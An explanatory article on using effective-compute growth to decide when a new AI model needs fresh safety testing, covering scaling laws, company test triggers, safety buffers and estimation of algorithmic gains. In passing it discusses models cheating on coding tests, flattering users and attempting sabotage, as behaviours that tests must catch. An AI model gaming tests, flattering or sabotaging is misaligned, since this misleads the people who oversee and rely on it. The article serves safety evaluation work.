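# Effective-compute increase as a limit on how far a new AI model's behavior can differ from its predecessor's

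## What the compute comparison is meant to show

Effective compute measures how much training an AI model has had, adjusted for how good the training method was. Developers of large AI models have used it to decide when a new model differs enough from an older one to need a fresh round of safety tests. Often, a developer has tested model A thoroughly and some months later has model B, made with a longer training run, a better one, or both. The developer then needs to know which of the findings about A still hold for B, because full testing is slow. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a safety policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a target of about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that follows it.

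*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is a guide to writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It treats every model update, retraining run or new tool as a change that may invalidate existing evidence, and it has a separate type of claim for comparing a new version with the old one. Such a claim could rest mainly on a limit on how much effective compute increases between versions. The reasoning is that a new model with only slightly more effective compute than its predecessor will behave much as the predecessor did.

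### Training, and how developers measure it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses this rule in arguing for compute as a regulatory metric.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text and other data, such as the next word of a web page, from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training is all the training that follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer further training a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that uses the model's own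 attempts. For example, the model writes programs, an automatic check runs them, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is answering. This is a problem for effective compute because the concept was developed around pretraining.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates training compute, model size or data to a model's results. The result is often the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A typical curve has the form

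loss = a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and a and α are constants that come out of the fit. Take α = 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration. Four times the compute then multiplies the loss by 4^(−0.05), or about 0.93, a fall of 7%. The curve is smooth, which is much of the appeal. Going from loss to useful ability is less tidy, and *Training Compute Thresholds* goes no further than to observe that improvements in loss tend to correlate with improvements in capability.

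### Effective compute

Two developers can use the same number of operations and produce models of very different quality, because one had cleaner data or a better algorithm. Effective compute puts both models on one scale. It is the training compute that a fixed baseline recipe would have needed to match a given model's performance.

A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. The baseline recipe forms a rising line. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line lies to the left. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain (the post's term is "compute efficiency gain"), and effective compute is that gain times the training compute used.

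Write K for the ratio of B's effective compute to A's. Then

K = (training compute of B ÷ training compute of A) × (compute-equivalent gain of B's recipe over A's)

Suppose training A took 10^25 FLOP, and training B took twice as much with a recipe twice as efficient. A's recipe would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to produce a model as good as B, so K = 2 × 2 = 4. The current version of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains the same calculation with different numbers, where three times the compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms make a ninefold "effective scaleup". On the illustrative curve above, a K of 4 makes B's loss 7% lower. It does not make B four times as capable, and how much the lower loss helps on a real task is a separate question.

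The multiplication is exact only if the better recipe gives the same gain at every scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses effective compute throughout, lists this assumption among the concept's weaknesses, since an innovation might cut the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of two and a huge one by a factor of ten. It also notes that effective compute does not distinguish progress that makes existing abilities cheaper from progress that creates new ones. Old tests are much more likely to still apply to a new model that does the same things for less money than to one that does new things, but the two could have the same K.

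### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it is made to try, while a propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never tell one, and another model that is no better at lying may flatter its users whenever they seem to want it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

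Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into formulas. For a capability, they take the chance of success on a task to be

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A higher θ never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

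σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model and an overcautious one both miss the best option, and neither needs better arithmetic.

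Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models toward one extreme or the other on four traits, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Models with similar capability profiles then performed differently, in ways the measured propensities predicted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on that work, describes such shifts as produced by system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. A prompt uses no training compute, so K between the model with the prompt and the model without it is exactly 1, yet the propensity still changes. These traits are mild (one is a preference for red over blue) and a prompt is not a training run, so the result has no direct bearing on how deception changes from one model generation to the next, but it does rule out the idea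 that capability determines propensity.

### The argument from A to B

The inference from a small K to similar behavior has four premises. It helps to name them, since different evidence bears on each.

1. The measurement premise: the developer's estimate of K is correct.
2. The capability premise: the difference between what A can do and what B can do depends on K, so that a small K means a small difference.
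3. The behavior premise: the behavior of interest changes little when capability changes little.
4. The same-training premise: nothing else in training changed that matters for that behavior.

The measurement premise is harder to meet than the simple multiplication suggests, because developers can only estimate the gain from a better recipe. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better pretraining algorithms alone double effective compute about every eight months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over one year, that range implies a gain of about 1.8 to 6.3 times. Even with no increase in training compute, a developer relying on that trend could not tell whether K was above or below 4.

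The capability premise can fail even when the estimate is exact. K summarizes performance on a set of tasks, and a model can improve modestly on average while improving a lot at one of them. If the tasks behind K are mostly coding and science, a small K is decent evidence about those abilities but weaker evidence about others, such as persuasion.

Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the behavior premise and the same-training premise, since the argument relies on them to get from what B can do to what B will do. If a developer builds B from the same pretrained model as A but changes the reinforcement learning to reward answers users like, K might be barely above 1. Flattery would still be likely to change, because the same-training premise is false for the part of training that affects it.

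A conclusion can lack support even when each premise is well supported. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) shows that two sound inferences can fail to form a chain because the first establishes something different from what the second assumes. People miss this when the same broad term is used for both. Reynolds gives the example of legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of invented content based on how they had built it. A later evaluation found invented content on more than 17% of queries.

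"Capability" can mean different things in different studies. One study might find that exam scores rise smoothly with effective compute, and another that models with similar scores on long software tasks cheat at similar rates. Even if both are right, they don't connect effective compute to cheating without evidence linking exam scores to scores on long software tasks. Reynolds would have the analyst check that adjoining links in the argument agree on the object, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For model versions, this means at least the same model with the same tools, the same kind of task, and the same definition of the behavior.

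### The claim as a formula

Let r(A) be the rate of some behavior in model A, meaning the share of runs in which it occurs across a fixed set of test situations, and let r(B) be the rate for B across the same situations. The claim is then

if K < k, then |r(B) − r(A)| ≤ ε

where k is the chosen limit on growth in effective compute and ε is the largest change in the rate that the developer is prepared to leave untested. The situations belong in the claim because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn, a single summary rate is sensitive to the mixture of cases behind it. If the test set for B contains more tempting cases, r(B) will rise with no change in the model.

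Suppose A cheats on 2% of a set of coding tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The developer sets k = 4 and ε at one percentage point. For a B with K = 3, the claim is that its cheating rate lies between 1% and 3%. Anyone can check this by running B on the tasks.

The same ε would be too large to be useful for rare, serious behavior. If A attempts sabotage in one run out of 100,000, B's rate could be one percentage point higher, or roughly one in 100, and still satisfy the formula. That is a thousandfold increase, from 10 attempts to about 10,000 over a million runs. Such behavior requires a far smaller ε or a limit on the ratio r(B) ÷ r(A), and the original tests of A must have been large enough to measure a rate of one in 100,000.

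It is also worth splitting ε into the part that the compute limit controls and the part that it does not. Let c be the largest change in the rate that the gain in capability could produce, and t the largest change that all other differences in training could produce. The total change is at most c + t, so the claim holds if

c + t ≤ ε

If the measurement, capability and behavior premises hold, lowering k shrinks c but doesn't affect t. A developer could set k as low as 1.1 and still have no bound on the change in behavior if they changed the reward in reinforcement learning. The same-training premise effectively assumes that t is close to zero, which requires evidence other than K.

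### From dangerous capabilities to propensities

Developers wrote their published rules about effective compute for a narrower purpose. The fourfold limit in Anthropic's 2025 policy helped decide when a model needed new tests for dangerous capabilities. These included helping someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company planned to track effective compute on datasets relevant to those capabilities, and called the method an open research question.

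For that purpose, the argument relies almost entirely on the measurement premise and the capability premise. The question is whether B can do something that A could not, and K summarizes what the models can do on related tasks. Only an error in one direction is dangerous, and a developer can allow for it by testing while the model is still well short of the threshold. Using the same limit for propensities depends on two more premises, the behavior premise and the same-training premise, which the capability rule did not need in this form. The margin is also harder to set, because a tendency can move in either direction and a small increase in capability doesn't determine which.

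Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own accord, relying partly on the model's similarity to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which people had already used widely. The private version includes a coarse estimate of the effective-compute increase between the two models, which the public version omits. Anthropic judged the models similar enough to rule out dramatic differences "in capabilities or reasoning styles", but described this reassurance as partial. It did not treat a small compute increase as enough to carry over its findings about a model's goals. For those, Anthropic would want to repeat at least part of the alignment audit (a set of tests for harmful goals and tendencies) on nearly any newly fine-tuned model, because small amounts of fine-tuning can change this kind of behavior significantly.

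A more recent argument from the same company relies directly on how the models were trained. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reconstructs one of the report's claims as follows. Earlier, less capable models behave like the newest ones because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Anthropic would have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment in the earlier models, and did not, so such misalignment is unlikely in the newest ones. This reconstruction relies on the similarity in training and on confidence in Anthropic's ability to catch misbehavior, and it does not use effective compute.

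## Choosing how large an increase calls for new tests

The formula for the claim does not set a value for its limit, k. Four companies have published a figure for something similar. OpenAI chose 2, Anthropic chose 4, and Google and the South Korean internet company NAVER chose 6. Each figure was a trigger, meaning that reaching it required a new round of testing. All four have since dropped their figures. The old rules are still a useful starting point because two of the companies explained how their figure fitted with a margin of safety, and one of those two later reported how its rule had worked in practice.

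### The rules as the companies wrote them

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these rules in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its scaling policy. The company committed to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. The fourfold threshold covered growth in training, while the three-month interval covered better fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements, which can make a finished model more capable without a new large training run. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need testing after smaller increases, such as 2x.

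OpenAI (2023) followed in December with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after an increase of more than 2x in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough clause is sensible, since a new method may bring new abilities before anyone has worked out its effect on K. But OpenAI gave no criterion for a "major" breakthrough.

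In version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By August of that year, NAVER (2024) had adopted almost the same figures for its most capable systems, but its sixfold increase was in "performance", and it mentioned the amount of computing only as a possible indicator. These quantities are very different, since on the illustrative curve used earlier, six times the compute lowers the loss by only about 9%, far from a sixfold increase in performance. An outsider could not have checked NAVER's rule without asking the company how it measured performance.

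Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October, kept the 4x threshold and lengthened the calendar clause to six months. Anthropic first quickly assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. That meant either an increase of 4x or more in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic set the second limit in calendar time because it had no metric for such improvements. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the same rule.

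| Policy | Increase that triggered tests | Calendar clause | Stated safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None; "as often as needed" | No figure |
| Google, 2024 | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
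| NAVER, August 2024 | 6x "performance" | 3 months | No figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to 2025 | 4x effective compute | 6 months of fine-tuning | Dropped |

These rules did not last long. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. By that December, only Anthropic and NAVER still used a multiple. OpenAI and Google had switched to judging whether a model's capabilities had changed meaningfully, and Microsoft had a six-month clause with no multiple.

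Anthropic then rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable", which the policy doesn't define with a number. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains neither the sixfold trigger nor the three-month cycle. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reported that NAVER had replaced a single standard centered on performance with criteria that include context, use and impact. A developer who picks 4x today therefore can't defend it as current industry practice.

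### Why the increments are multiples

All of these triggers are factors, where a company could have chosen a fixed number of FLOP. The reason comes from the shape of the scaling law. The simple curve given earlier left out a constant, and a fuller version is

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

where E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, a × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. If a developer multiplies the compute C by k, the reducible loss becomes

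a × (kC)^(−α) = k^(−α) × a × C^(−α)

Multiplying C by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−α), whatever the starting value of C. With α at 0.05, as before, each doubling of C cuts the reducible loss by 3.4%.

Suppose a developer instead tested after every additional 10^25 FLOP. Going from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP doubles the compute and cuts the reducible loss by 3.4%. Adding the same amount at 10^27 FLOP increases the compute by only 1% and cuts the reducible loss by about 0.05%. The developer would be testing its largest models constantly, even though they would barely change between tests.

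Factors also compound, so a developer who compares each model only with the one before it can miss a large total increase. Suppose a company releases four models, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. No single step is close to 4x, but the fourth model has 1.5^4, or about 5.1 times, the effective compute of the starting model. Anthropic's 2024 wording avoided this problem by measuring from the last model to undergo comprehensive testing. Anyone evaluating a claim about K should check that model A is the last fully tested model, which may be several releases back.

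Google gave the only translation of its number into something more concrete. In a footnote, it put a 6x increase in effective compute at roughly a 2 to 2.5 times larger model. Google did not show its working, but a common approximation comes close to the same range. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is its size) multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer increases both by a factor s, compute grows by s², so size grows with the square root of compute:

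s = √6 ≈ 2.45

That is the top of Google's range. The bottom would fit a case where part of the 6x comes from better training methods. Doubling both the parameters and the data takes four times the compute, and a 1.5x gain in efficiency brings the total to 6x. Using the same square-root rule, 4x corresponds to a model twice the size and 2x to one about 1.4 times the size. Google warned that there is no direct relationship between effective compute and model size. A developer could use all of its extra compute to train on more data without changing the model's size.

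The power law is a good reason to use a factor, but it doesn't favor any particular one.

### How soon each multiple comes round

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time until it has grown by k is

t = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

in months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that training compute grows 4.1x a year and efficiency 3x, so that g = 12.3. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead, g = 41. Both rates are illustrative. For comparison, Anthropic's 2024 policy has a rough estimate for the leading models of 2018 to 2024, which multiplies 4.2x a year for compute, 2.8x for algorithms and an informal 3x for post-training to get about 35x.

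| Multiple | At 12.3x a year | At 35x a year | At 41x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 months | 2.3 months | 2.2 months |
| 4x | 6.6 months | 4.7 months | 4.5 months |
| 6x | 8.6 months | 6.0 months | 5.8 months |

With a three-month calendar clause, neither the 4x nor the 6x trigger ever comes first in this table. Under steady growth, the calendar would have determined when Anthropic tested in 2023 and when Google tested in 2024. With a six-month clause, the calendar still comes first at 12.3x a year, by about two and a half weeks, but the 4x trigger comes first at both faster rates.

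An individual developer's effective compute doesn't grow steadily. Its best model may stay at about the same level for months and then jump when a large training run finishes. A rule therefore needs both the multiple, to catch the jumps, and the calendar clause, to catch slow accumulation between them.

A rule with both limits still leaves a smaller gap, because a model can fall just short of each at once. For example, a model might have slightly under 4x from pretraining and slightly under six months of post-training improvements. On Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year, six months of improvements are worth √3, or about 1.7x. The combined increase since the last full tests would be nearly 7x, and the 2024 rule would not have required another round unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one. With a three-month clause, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 5.3x.

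### The safety buffer

A developer who tests at intervals may discover a dangerous capability only after the model has had it for some time. To prevent this, the developer can design warning tests that a model will pass before it becomes dangerous. The gap between passing these tests and becoming dangerous is the safety buffer.

Let D be the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous level, and suppose that the warning test first goes off at D ÷ b. The buffer is then b. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the warning at one round of tests, and the developer doesn't test again until effective compute has grown by k. At that point the model stands at

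(k ÷ b) × D

so b has to be at least as large as k. The tests themselves take time, and training may continue while they run. If effective compute grows by a factor h during the round, the condition becomes

b ≥ k × h

Anthropic set k at 4 and aimed for a b of 6. In the worst case, a new round of tests would begin with the model at two-thirds of D, leaving room for another 1.5x of growth. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that it could keep training safely during the tests. Google made the buffer equal to the interval. It planned tests that it was confident would give a warning before a model came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of the dangerous level. With b and k both at 6, in the worst case a model would reach D just as the next round began. Google would then have had to stop training for the tests, or hope that the warnings came earlier than planned.

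Anthropic's later target for a full round of testing is one month. In that time, effective compute grows by about 1.23x if the yearly rate is 12.3x, and by about 1.36x if it is 41x. A 4x interval therefore needs a buffer of 4.9x or 5.5x, and Anthropic's 6x buffer covers both. A 6x interval needs a buffer of 7.4x or 8.2x.

Yearly averages understate how fast effective compute can grow during a training run. Suppose a 100-day run uses compute at a constant rate and will end with 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model. It passes 4x on day 25. If the developer starts a 30-day round of tests then and keeps training, the tests finish on day 55, when the run has 2.2 times the compute it had on day 25. The 1.5x buffer runs out on day 38, so this developer would need to pause, test faster or start with a bigger buffer. Partly trained models can also look weaker than they are, as Anthropic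 acknowledged in 2023, because they haven't yet had the fine-tuning that brings out their abilities. The company committed to do some fine-tuning before testing them.

### What Anthropic found when it applied its rule

Specifying a 6x buffer is easier than building a test that provides one. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing at least half of the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic described the 50% threshold as a conservative choice that implemented the safety buffer, but gave no calculation connecting the threshold to the buffer. A model that passes three of the five tasks might be 2x, 6x or 20x short of the dangerous level. Finding out would require scores from a series of increasingly large models, extrapolated to models that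 don't yet exist.

Anthropic's response depended on that distance. If a warning had gone off too early, with a buffer greater than 6x, the company was to write new tests before it resumed training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company was to lock down access to the weights (the model's learned parameters) immediately and consider deleting them.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. In the results, dated October 2024 and still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Anthropic explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions about buffers, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly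 with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic's new policy of the same month replaced the 6x figure with informal forecasts of how further scaling and research would affect test results. The policy still described a precise buffer as a goal, but said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support one. The company therefore had a value for k but no longer had one for b, and without b there is no way to show that any given k is small enough. Lengthening the calendar clause from three months to six made this worse, if anything, because it raised the combined maximum from 5.3x, which was within the old 6x buffer, to nearly 7x.

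The review also reported that Anthropic had completed its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, a delay that it said had let its teams improve their elicitation. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these gaps had led it to underestimate its models by much. But it concluded that a three-month cycle led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods, so it extended the cycle to six months.

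### Small steps and large ones

The obvious argument for a large multiple is that it reduces the time spent testing. If a round of tests takes a month and effective compute grows 12.3x a year, testing after every 2x increase takes up about 30% of the year, compared with 15% for every 4x and 12% for every 6x. At 41x a year, the figures are 45%, 22% and 17%. The number of rounds is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the multiple, so going from 2x to 4x halves it, while going from 4x to 6x removes less than a quarter of the remaining rounds. Testing time alone therefore gives only a modest reason to prefer 6x to 4x.

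A better argument for larger steps, which Anthropic's experience suggests, is that a rushed test can be worse than a late one. If testers fail to draw out an ability that the model has, everyone is falsely reassured until the next round of tests. Very small steps are also hard to measure. A developer who knows K only to within a factor of two cannot tell a 2x increase from no increase, and would end up testing either every model or an arbitrary selection.

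The argument for small steps is that an ability can appear quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success at some dangerous task quadruple with each doubling of effective compute, and that the last tested model succeeded 5% of the time. The success rate would be 17% after a 2x increase, 46% after 4x, and 65% after 6x. A developer that tests only after a 6x increase could see the model succeed occasionally in one round and most of the time in the next, with no test in between. For an ability that improves more gradually, testing at 2x, 4x or 6x would give much the same warning. But the developer has to choose the multiple before knowing which kind of ability it is dealing with.

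One way around this is to vary the step, with long steps while a model is far from danger and short ones as it gets close. Anthropic allowed for this in its 2025 policy. If tests showed a model just barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. The buffer condition gives a rough way of setting the shorter step. If the developer estimates that the model is a factor d below the dangerous level, the next step should satisfy

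k ≤ d ÷ h

If d = 3 and effective compute grows 1.23x during a month of tests, the step can be at most 2.4x. If the estimate of d could be too high by a factor of 1.5, the maximum step falls to 1.6x. This procedure is more defensible than using 4x everywhere, but it requires estimating d, and Anthropic said it could not make that kind of prediction with confidence.

### The evidence behind 2, 4 and 6

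None of the four companies published data to support its number. OpenAI, Anthropic and NAVER gave no derivation for theirs, and Google's remark about model size describes how big a 6x step is but not why it would be safe. *Training Compute Thresholds* makes a general case for compute as a metric, which supports having a trigger but would support 3x or 10x equally well. The only figure a company changed in light of published experience was the calendar interval, and that experience concerned the quality of the tests and did not include measurements of how much models had changed between them.

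A developer could get better evidence by taking pairs of its own past models that differ by about the proposed k, running the full tests on both, and counting how often the newer model's results would have changed a safety decision. But few developers have many such pairs. If none of ten pairs showed a changed decision, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that such changes occur in fewer than about 26% of steps of that size, even if the ten were a fair sample of future steps. Thirty pairs without a change would lower that limit to about 10%. A few comparisons without a change are therefore weak support for skipping tests when the possible harm is severe.

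For propensities there is less still to go on. The buffer logic assumes a known dangerous level that the model approaches from below, and a tendency to flatter or cheat may have no such level. A developer would have to work from ε, the tolerated change in the rate, and t, which here again means the part due to other differences in training. Suppose the developer also knew s, the most that the rate can change through capability with each doubling of effective compute. The largest acceptable multiple would then be

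k = 2^((ε − t) ÷ s)

With ε at 1 percentage point, t at 0.4 and s at 0.3, this gives k = 4. If s is 0.6, k falls to 2. If t equals ε, the exponent is zero and k is 1, so the developer would have to test every new model with any more effective compute than the last. None of the policies with a 2x, 4x or 6x rule contains an estimate of s or t for any behavior.

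## Estimating effective compute from training compute and algorithmic gains

A rule such as "test again at 4x" is only useful if someone can estimate K. The direct way is to multiply the ratio of B's training compute to A's by the compute-equivalent gain of B's recipe over A's. Counting training compute is mostly bookkeeping, but the gain is much harder to estimate, and published estimates of how much it grows in a year range from about 1.1x to 300x.

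A developer can take the steps in this order:

1. Count the training compute of A and B by the same convention.
2. Decide how to treat synthetic data, teacher models and reused weights, and apply that decision to both models.
3. Fix A's recipe as the baseline.
4. Measure how much compute B's whole recipe saves against that baseline, at several scales.
5. Extrapolate the saving to B's scale and carry the uncertainty through to K.

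### Counting the training compute

A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token (a word or fragment of a word). For such a model, the standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it.

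A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N should be the number of active parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1 trillion parameters as N would overstate this tenfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

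C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 26 days at 40% utilization, also perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. Both calculations are worth doing where possible, because a large disagreement may mean that someone used the wrong peak speed (chips run faster at lower numerical precision) or included time lost to failed runs.

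K depends only on the ratio between the two models, so a 20% error that affects both equally cancels out. Counting the same improvement twice, however, makes K wrong. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post skeptical of high estimates of progress, gives the example of a company that buys more chips, after which utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5x efficiency gain, but the hardware formula already includes it.

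Training costs are misleading for a similar reason. According to the same post, nanochat, a small open-source language model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about 1/600 of the training cost. The post's rough breakdown is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software optimized for the hardware and 8x from better data. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, so the compute-equivalent gain on these figures is about 40x.

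### Synthetic data, teacher models and reused weights

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The 6ND estimate for a new model omits the compute used to train the teacher and to generate synthetic text, although the new model benefits from both. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

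According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act count synthetic data generation as training compute, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. Including synthetic data generation can decide whether a model is covered by a legal threshold in FLOP. When estimating K, a developer can either include it or leave it out, as long as they do so consistently, because effective compute is defined by performance, and any compute left out of the count will be included in the algorithmic gain.

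Suppose training model A took 10^25 FLOP. Training model B took 2 × 10^25, and another model used 0.5 × 10^25 to generate B's synthetic data. B performs as well as A's recipe would have with 8 × 10^25. If the developer leaves out the synthetic data, B has 2x the training compute and a 4x algorithmic gain. If the developer includes it, B has 2.5x the compute and a 3.2x gain. Either way, K = 8. But if the 2.5x comes from a regulatory filing and the 4x from a research team that left out the synthetic data, the developer will get K = 10.

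Distillation also has a limit that the formula doesn't capture. Epoch AI points out that if a developer's largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's capabilities with less compute, but it does not produce greater capabilities at 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for a new flagship model should therefore exclude distillation gains measured on small models.

Training compute is simpler to compare when B starts from A's weights. If B adds 20% more training, its training compute is 1.2 times A's. Counting only the new training would give 0.2, as if B had lost most of what A learned. The Commission's guidelines use a different comparison for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification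 is an indication that the modifier has become a provider in its own right. This threshold helps allocate legal responsibility, but it doesn't show that behavior stays the same below 1.33 times the original compute.

### The gain as a function of scale

The formula for K given earlier assumes the same gain at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function f(C). If the baseline recipe needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new recipe needs

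C ÷ f(C)

B's effective compute is then the value C* that satisfies

C* ÷ f(C*) = training compute of B

and K is C* divided by the training compute of A. If f is 2 at every scale, C* is simply twice B's training compute, as in the original formula.

Scaling laws show when f will change with scale. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−α) with the baseline recipe and as C^(−α′) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute saved gives

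f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster and the gain grows with scale, even if the recipe doesn't change. A recipe with a smaller exponent could look good in small tests but do worse than the baseline in a large run.

In this definition, the recipe is everything except the amount of compute, so it includes how a developer divides compute between model size and data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) had to correct for this division in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text regardless of their size, so the balance between size and data differed between models. Whitfill and his coauthors replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, which improved the fit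 of their model of how performance grows with compute. If B's developer divides the extra compute inefficiently, perhaps to get a small model that is cheap to run, K will be lower than an estimate based on the FLOP count.

### From image classifiers to language models

Early studies measured the algorithmic gain as a single number. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. They trained open-source models until each reached AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, with five guesses allowed per image. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. They combined this gain with the growth in training compute to estimate that the largest AI experiments had 7.5 million times more effective training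 compute in 2018 than in 2012.

Even in this clean experiment, the measured gain depended on training details. Smoothing the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) often raised the measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times, while hardly changing the models' final accuracy. The original AlexNet also trained for longer than it needed to. Stopping after 62 passes through the data instead of 90 would have given almost the same accuracy and lowered the measured gain to 30x.

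The choice of target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the required compute halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. The faster rate would imply a gain of roughly 250,000x a year, which reflects the method more than progress in computer vision.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month doubling time mentioned earlier, estimated algorithmic gains statistically instead of by retraining old models. It took a scaling law, allowed the efficiency with which models use parameters and data to grow at a constant exponential rate, and fitted it to about 230 published language models. Its central estimate of the doubling time was 8.4 months. For 2014 to 2023, it pooled the doubling times from the ten versions of its statistical model that predicted best and extrapolated a gain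 of about 22,000x, although it did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000x.

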